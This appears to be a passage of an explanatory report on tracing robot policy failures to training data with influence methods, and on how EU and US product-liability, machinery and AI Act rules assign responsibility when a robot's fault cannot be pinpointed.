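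The way developers prepare the data can also cause failures. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a household-robot competition, describes how its developers reviewed a 2025 policy's failures by hand and found a training signal that often led the policy to stop before finishing the task. They removed the signal by changing the data loader, the code that feeds demonstrations into training, to cut each demonstration off earlier.

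### The layers of data

π0.5 starts from a vision-language model trained on web data. In its first phase of robot training, Black and colleagues mixed more web data with recordings from many types of laboratory robot, from fixed arms in homes, and from mobile robots in about 100 homes (some 400 hours). In the second phase they dropped the laboratory recordings, kept only successful robot episodes below a length limit, and added examples of people directing the robot step by step in words.

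Fine-tuning for one site or task can use very little data. *Tri-Info* (2026) describes a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 56 demonstrations. Some developers then add reinforcement learning. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a model that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

| Layer | Who can usually inspect it |
|---|---|
| Web images and text | Anyone, for public datasets; only the developer, for much of what went into the base model |
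| Pooled robot demonstrations | Anyone, for public collections; only the developer, for in-house recordings |
| Fine-tuning for one site | The buyer, if the buyer supplied the demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning | Whoever ran the training |

The largest public collection of robot data, Open X-Embodiment, holds over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. But *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most industrial models train mainly on their developers' own data, and that many papers describe their training data in incompatible units or don't quantify it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is more specific than most, reporting that 85% of the examples in the model's second training stage came from in-house robot data. Knowing this share still doesn't let an outsider search the recordings for a black bowl. The fine-tuning demonstrations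 are often the only training data a buyer can inspect, so there is a risk of blaming them by default.

Developers can test the effect of a whole layer of training data by retraining the model without it. According to Kadam and Parsa, such tests on π0.5 showed that data from other robots and environments mattered for success in unfamiliar homes. The web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

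### What one demonstration contributes

Testing every demonstration in this way would take one training run for each, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls typically infeasible. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. If f is the outcome of interest, θ the trained weights, n the number of demonstrations and ℓ(z, θ) the model's error on demonstration z, then leaving out z changes f by about

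(1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇ℓ, is the gradient of the error on z with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training error, and its inverse converts that gradient into how much the weights would change. ∇f converts the change in the weights into a change in the outcome.

A toy policy has a single weight θ, the distance at which it closes the gripper regardless of where the bowl is. It learned from ten demonstrations, seven with the bowl at 40 cm and three with it at 30 cm. Training minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², where x is the demonstrated distance, so θ is the mean, 37 cm. The gripper therefore closes 3 cm short of a bowl at 40 cm. Here H = 1, and if f is θ itself, the estimated effect of leaving out one of the 30 cm demonstrations is (37 − 30)/10 = 0.7 cm.

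| Demonstrations left out | Estimated closing distance | Actual closing distance |
|---|---|---|
| One at 30 cm | 37.7 cm | 37.8 cm |
| All three at 30 cm | 39.1 cm | 40.0 cm |

The estimate is good for one demonstration but worse for three, because adding up their separate effects ignores how they interact. If the grasp works only within 1 cm of the bowl, it would still have failed with one or even two of the three demonstrations left out, so only the three together are a cause. In a real dataset, responsibility may be spread over hundreds of recordings.

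### From CUPID to billion-parameter models

For a robot, the outcome of interest is whether the whole attempt succeeds, which depends on many actions in a row. CUPID therefore estimates how much each step of a demonstration ξ raised or lowered the probability of each action the robot took, and combines these influences:

score(ξ) = average over attempts of (R/T) × (sum of the influences)

R is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and T is the number of steps. A demonstration that made the actions in failed attempts more likely gets a low score.

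Agia and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks and three tasks with a real arm. For each real task, they used 25 attempts to score the demonstrations, retrained the policy on a selection of them, and ran it 25 more times. With the altered bin, the retrained policies picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

In another task, the arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. The demonstrations showed horizontal pulls mostly against a white background. Against that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, and it succeeded in only 11 of 25 attempts. When trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected, it succeeded in 21. A rival method that learns to distinguish failed scenes from successful ones apparently identified the stacked book, which was present in the failures,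 as the cause, when the actual cause was the background.

This is strong evidence because the researchers retrained the policies. But they measured success rates after changing many demonstrations at once, and tracing a single failure is harder. An investigator who already knows that a logged command was bad could leave out R and estimate which demonstrations made that command more likely. In the work described here, nobody has yet checked these estimates by retraining without those demonstrations and rerunning the failed attempt.

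Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and CUPID computed them only for small policies. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients and approximated H with less computation, which cut the total for π0 on 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. On a real robot with six tasks, keeping the best-scored two thirds of 720 demonstrations raised success from 60% to 68%. That is 12 more successes in 150 attempts, which could be luck. Keeping a random two thirds gave 50%, and this comparison is more convincing. *ATHENA* covers only the fine-tuning data and warns that the estimates may not carry over to the pretraining data, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

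Influence scores can also help to find recordings that should not have been in the dataset. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) trained GR00T N1 on 60 successful and 40 failed banana grasps, then kept the 60 recordings with the highest scores. Of the recorded steps they kept, 83.6% came from successful grasps, up from 58.7% in the full set, but about a sixth still came from failures. In a different test, they ranked the demonstrations three times with different random seeds. The rankings agreed at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so an investigator who repeats the analysis may get a somewhat different list.

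The scores also depend on what else is in the dataset. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide which demonstrations to collect next, and recomputes them after every batch because each added example of a useful task makes the next one less useful. A score computed on today's dataset may therefore be wrong for the version of the model that failed last month.

### Do the scores find the right examples?

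The formula assumes that training has settled at a true minimum of the error, which large networks rarely reach. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how much this matters for language models. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. When only the first model learned the property, they knew that the removed sentences should rank highest.

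With the best of three influence methods, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the relevant property for one grammatical construction, but only 30% did for another. An ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time for the second construction. For facts, the best results were 35% and 26% on two collections of text. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, often mentioning only one of the two names in a fact such as Paris being the capital of France.

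Removing the supporting sentences often didn't remove the knowledge, either. The model trained on Wikipedia learned about 660 of the facts its text supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got roughly 60% of them right. If VLAs behave similarly, a robot may keep an unwanted behavior even after a developer deletes every demonstration of it. These were small language models, each trained once, so the percentages don't transfer to robots. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions can lead to "unwarranted blame", which would matter if a company used them to hold a supplier of demonstrations responsible for an accident.

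### Is the situation in the demonstrations at all?

A simpler check is to search the demonstrations for the situation in which the robot failed. If the bowl was 40 cm away, but between 25 and 35 cm away in every demonstration, that difference is a plausible explanation for the failure, especially if the policy ties its movements to positions seen in training. A buyer can run this check on the site's own demonstrations without the model's weights or gradients.

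The search should cover combinations of features as well as single features. In the book task, many demonstrations had white backgrounds and many had vertical pulls, but fewer had both. The search should also cover the moments just before the error. *LEAF* (2026) points out that compounding errors can carry a policy away from the demonstrations even when the starting scene was in training.

The training data may have caused a failure even if it includes similar demonstrations. For the altered bin, an image search would return many matching recordings because the shifted weight was invisible. *DataMIL* (2025) also notes that the demonstrations most similar to a task aren't always the ones that help a policy learn it. If there are no similar demonstrations, the gap still may not have caused the failure, since π0.5 can clean kitchens that weren't in its training data. The developer can test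 this by adding demonstrations of the missing situation and retraining. If the robot then succeeds, the gap becomes a more likely explanation, though the extra data may have improved the policy in other ways.

### Tying a robot to its data

All of these checks require knowing which data went into the model on the robot. The run-time log gives the model version, and the developer has to keep records that connect that version to its training:

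| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights, and of the model they started from | Confirming which training run produced the robot's model |
| List of recordings used and rejected, with source and date | Searching for the failed situation |
| Mixing ratios, training settings and random seeds | Retraining with one thing changed |
| Data loader and normalisation statistics | Finding errors in how the data were prepared |
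| The robot's own attempts, with rewards and corrections | Tracing behaviour learned after the demonstrations |
| Test results for each version | Finding out when a failure first appeared |

Normalisation statistics are easy to overlook. Black and colleagues rescale the actions in each dataset from that dataset's own range to between −1 and 1. If the range is −10 to 10 cm in one dataset and −5 to 5 cm in another, an output of 0.6 means 6 cm with the first set of statistics and 3 cm with the second. Loading the second set when the first is needed would leave the hand 3 cm short, with nothing wrong in the demonstrations or the weights. The record in *Tri-Info* is a good small example of what to keep. It lists the base model, training code, data format, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, and states that the statistics came from the same 56 demonstrations.

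Published records of large models are often less clear. NVIDIA documented versions N1.5 to N1.7 of GR00T in release notes rather than papers. Kadam and Parsa found that the notes for N1.6 describe its vision-language model as a variant of Cosmos-Reason-2B, while the change log for N1.7 gives the same component a different name. They could not tell whether the two names refer to the same model.

Training records also need to cover data generated in response to a model's own failures. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents diagnose a VLA's failures and write programs that generate corrective demonstrations for fine-tuning. The developer needs to keep the diagnoses and programs as well as the demonstrations, because a wrong diagnosis could teach the robot a new error. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026)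 recommends storing failed attempts with structured labels and reusing them as tests for later versions.

An investigator who has archived versions of the model can replay the logged inputs and noise on them to find which update introduced the bad command. If every later version also produces that command, four replays are enough to find the update among 16. But an update may change much more than the data. Between N1.6 and N1.7, GR00T got 20,000 hours of human video, a different vision-language model, a new way of representing actions and an action module with half as many layers. To find out whether the video caused a new failure, NVIDIA would have to train N1.7 again without it.

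## What does the law require, and who answers when no cause can be named?

Suppose that a visitor is holding the near side of the black bowl when the gripper closes 3 cm short and breaks her finger. The arm followed its commands, but nobody can establish whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. Under the European Union's new liability rules, she may get compensation anyway. Other EU laws determine what the manufacturer has to record and report, and most of them don't apply yet:

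| Rules | Apply |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | To products first marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The last three dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the two AI Act dates by sixteen and twelve months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*.

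### Which robots count as high-risk?

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. One is a list of sensitive uses. The other, more relevant to robots, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when that product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

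The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA that is meant to move bowls but can break a finger would seem to still count.

The second condition is harder to meet. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires outside assessment for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. In the European Commission's example of a safety component, a vision system detects a person in a robot cell and stops the robot. A VLA that only moves bowls, while a separate controller handles safety, ensures no safety function. The high-risk rules might therefore not apply to the network that broke the finger, even though they cover a learned system that should have stopped the arm. The Regulation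 doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

A robot in a private kitchen may escape both sets of rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The radio rules, which would cover a robot with Wi-Fi, let manufacturers assess product safety themselves, according to the European Commission. An outside check that covers only radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk. However, the Machinery Regulation doesn't settle whether a robot that clears tables is a household appliance. The Commission expects most AI in smart appliances to stay outside the high-risk category because its failures are harmless, but that reasoning doesn't fit a robot with arms.

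The Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes this as a late amendment that long remained contentious. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act duty that Ko describes, which requires providers of high-risk robots to investigate serious incidents, therefore no longer applies directly to robots that are machinery. Their manufacturers will get such a duty through the new requirements.

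### Logs and instructions

The AI Act's own rules show what those requirements are likely to contain. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. None of these articles lists the items needed to replay a VLA, so a log without the starting noise or the exact images might still comply.

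The Machinery Regulation already contains two logging rules of its own:

| Record | Machines covered | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machinery with such software | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection |

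Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. This Regulation gives an injured person no right to them. The record-keeping requirements concern safety software, so a manufacturer could argue that they don't cover the version history of a VLA that only handles bowls. But a broader provision requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software.

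Authorities can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language, in a form people can understand. A VLA's weights don't fit that definition, and an authority that received only the surrounding code would learn little about why the gripper closed.

Another clause comes closer to requiring explanations. Where relevant, an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". The clause is one of the ergonomics rules, which are meant to reduce strain and stress on the operator. A robot could satisfy it with a sentence that helps people anticipate its movements. But the tests on reasoning VLAs showed that such a sentence may have little influence on the movement, so investigators shouldn't treat it as a record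 of the cause.

### Reporting before the cause is known

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents even if they can't yet fully explain them. Under *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died, or two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

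In the case of the visitor's broken finger, the provider would only need to find it reasonably likely that the AI system contributed, without determining whether the cause was a perception fault or a bad decision. The provider might still dispute whether a broken finger counts as serious harm to health under the Act.

The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would cover an engineer who retrains the VLA to test a theory about the accident. It less clearly covers a routine overnight update, which could also remove the version that issued the command.

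Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but it presumably changes little until the rules that define high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 or August 2028. For consumer products, general safety rules have required manufacturers to report accidents since December 2024.

### The visitor's claim

The visitor's own claim depends on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. An earlier version applied the new directive to products marketed after that date and the old directive to those marketed before it, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap. A robot first marketed in 2025 stays under the old rules.

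The visitor has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

If the visitor presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. This matters for a VLA because the manufacturer could otherwise hand over a disk of unlabelled activations, from which the visitor could learn almost nothing.

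The Directive then provides several presumptions:

| What the visitor shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
| The robot was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
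| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last row fits the visitor's case best. Technical complexity is the Directive's main example of an excessive difficulty, and its preamble mentions machine learning. According to the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link harder to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

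The effect of missing logs is less certain. A manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that never recorded the images may not have breached this duty. Under the preamble, a robot that lacks a legally required logging function breaches a safety requirement and is therefore presumed defective. The visitor has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Before that period ends, the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted safety data that it had to keep for only one year, so her lawyer should ask for the log immediately.

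### Compensation without a faulty component

Suppose the court hears experts and arrives at these invented probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability | Robot defective? |
|---|---|---|
| The network misjudged the bowl's position | 40% | Yes |
| The network closed the gripper too early | 35% | Yes |
| The camera delivered a faulty image | 10% | Yes |
| The visitor suddenly pushed her hand into the gripper | 15% | No |

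No single explanation is more likely than not, but the first three add up to 85%. The robot is defective in each of them, assuming that people are entitled to expect a kitchen robot not to break fingers in this way. The Directive doesn't attach a number to "likely", but 85% would presumably be enough. An engineer who wants to repair the robot still has to find out which of the three explanations is correct.

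The visitor could also make an argument that doesn't depend on what happened inside the network. If the gripper can close hard enough to break a finger, she can argue that the manufacturer should have limited its force, whatever the VLA commanded. A force measurement and a safety standard may be enough to support that argument. The jury in the *Benavides* case against Tesla likewise didn't need to know what happened inside the software.

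Under the old directive, courts had already accepted a general explanation in place of one specific to the individual case. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the court allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions even without scientific consensus. Test results showing that a VLA often fails when objects move slightly could be used in a similar way, but they would have to show a danger to people as well as a low success rate.

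The visitor doesn't have to find the responsible supplier either. The robot's manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it integrated or allowed someone to integrate, and the Directive counts software and connected digital services as components. The supplier of the VLA can also be liable. If both are liable, the visitor can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer. A university that releases a VLA for free outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that sells a robot containing that VLA is not.

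The dispute over the cause is therefore between the companies. If one supplier trained the whole network, they may not need to establish whether perception or decision failed. They would care more about whether the fault came from the camera, the base model or someone else's fine-tuning. A buyer who fine-tunes the VLA could count as a manufacturer, but only if the change is substantial, the original manufacturer did not authorise it, and the buyer then markets the robot or puts it to commercial use.

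### When the cause still matters

The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the robot was sold. This defence could work for a joint that wore out because the owner skipped maintenance, so the hardware tests may decide the case. It isn't available when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer therefore can't use this defence for a bad overnight update to a cloud VLA if it controls or authorised the update.

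Another defence applies if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. Being unable to explain the network isn't enough for this defence, because testing may still reveal that a VLA closes early even if the manufacturer can't say why. The published results on shifted objects would make it difficult to argue that nobody could have known about that weakness.

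Compensation can also shrink if the visitor was at fault, for example by reaching into the gripper after a warning. A third party's mistake, such as a remote operator's, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. They can be compensated for the injured finger or for damage to a privately owned bowl, but not for damage to the robot itself or to warehouse stock. If the gripper misses and nobody is hurt, the owner must rely on the contract with the seller or on other national law, where the exact cause may matter much more.

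### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) is an influential summary of that law. It allows a jury to infer a defect without identifying it if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. This rule resembles the EU presumption of a defect for obvious malfunctions. Claims about a bad design are often harder to prove because many states require evidence of a reasonable alternative, such as a gripper with a force limit.

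Reporting rules depend on where the accident happens. In 2021 the road-safety regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but the order doesn't cover robot arms. Employers must report a worker's death to the workplace-safety regulator within 8 hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. This rule doesn't require a report if a kitchen worker breaks a finger but isn't admitted to hospital, and it never requires the employer to preserve the robot's model version.

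### Is there a responsibility gap?

Compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and control it. Once a machine learns from experience, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict all its actions. For some harms, then, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

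Matthias's argument partly holds for VLAs. No engineer chose the command that closed the gripper, and nobody can yet say which weights should have been different. But people can control a risk without being able to predict each injury. A developer can measure how often the gripper closes on an artificial hand in 10,000 trials, limit its force, and decide whether to sell the robot. A developer that finds 50 dangerous closures and sells the robot without a force limit is responsible for taking that risk, even though it couldn't have predicted this visitor's injury. The argument is strongest where developers tested carefully and had no reason to expect the failure.

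Even then, a payment may not satisfy everyone. John Danaher argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people look for someone who deserves punishment after a serious harm, and that when an autonomous robot causes the harm, there may be no such person. Under strict liability, the visitor receives compensation without anyone identifying a wrongdoer, so this gap remains.

Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that people will blame the wrong person when a system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

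A remote operator who supervises ten robots could end up in this position. If the gripper closes half a second after the first visible sign of trouble, and the operator needs a second to notice and react, supervising gave them no real chance to prevent the injury. The Directive offers the operator some protection, because the manufacturer can't reduce the visitor's compensation by blaming them. But it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the operator. It also allows a reduction for the visitor's own fault, and she was even closer to the gripper. Elish's warning doesn't excuse every operator, as the case of the Tesla driver who overrode Autopilot shows. A log of what the operator saw, and when, helps distinguish an operator who was at fault from one who had no real chance to act.

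A third position holds that people can prevent the gap by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether anyone is responsible for a learning machine depends on the arrangements people make as well as the technology. The EU's rules partly work this way. One company has to keep the log, another may have to maintain the robot, and each can be held to its duty even if nobody finds out why the gripper closed. It is much easier to prove that a company deleted a log than which activation caused an injury.

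A robot can break someone's finger even when everyone has performed their assigned duties. Those duties may also be incomplete. The AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the supplier of a model in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. But the article containing this requirement is not among those that the Commission must reflect in the new machinery requirements. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a robot manufacturer that buys a closed VLA will have to negotiate that access itself, preferably before an accident happens.
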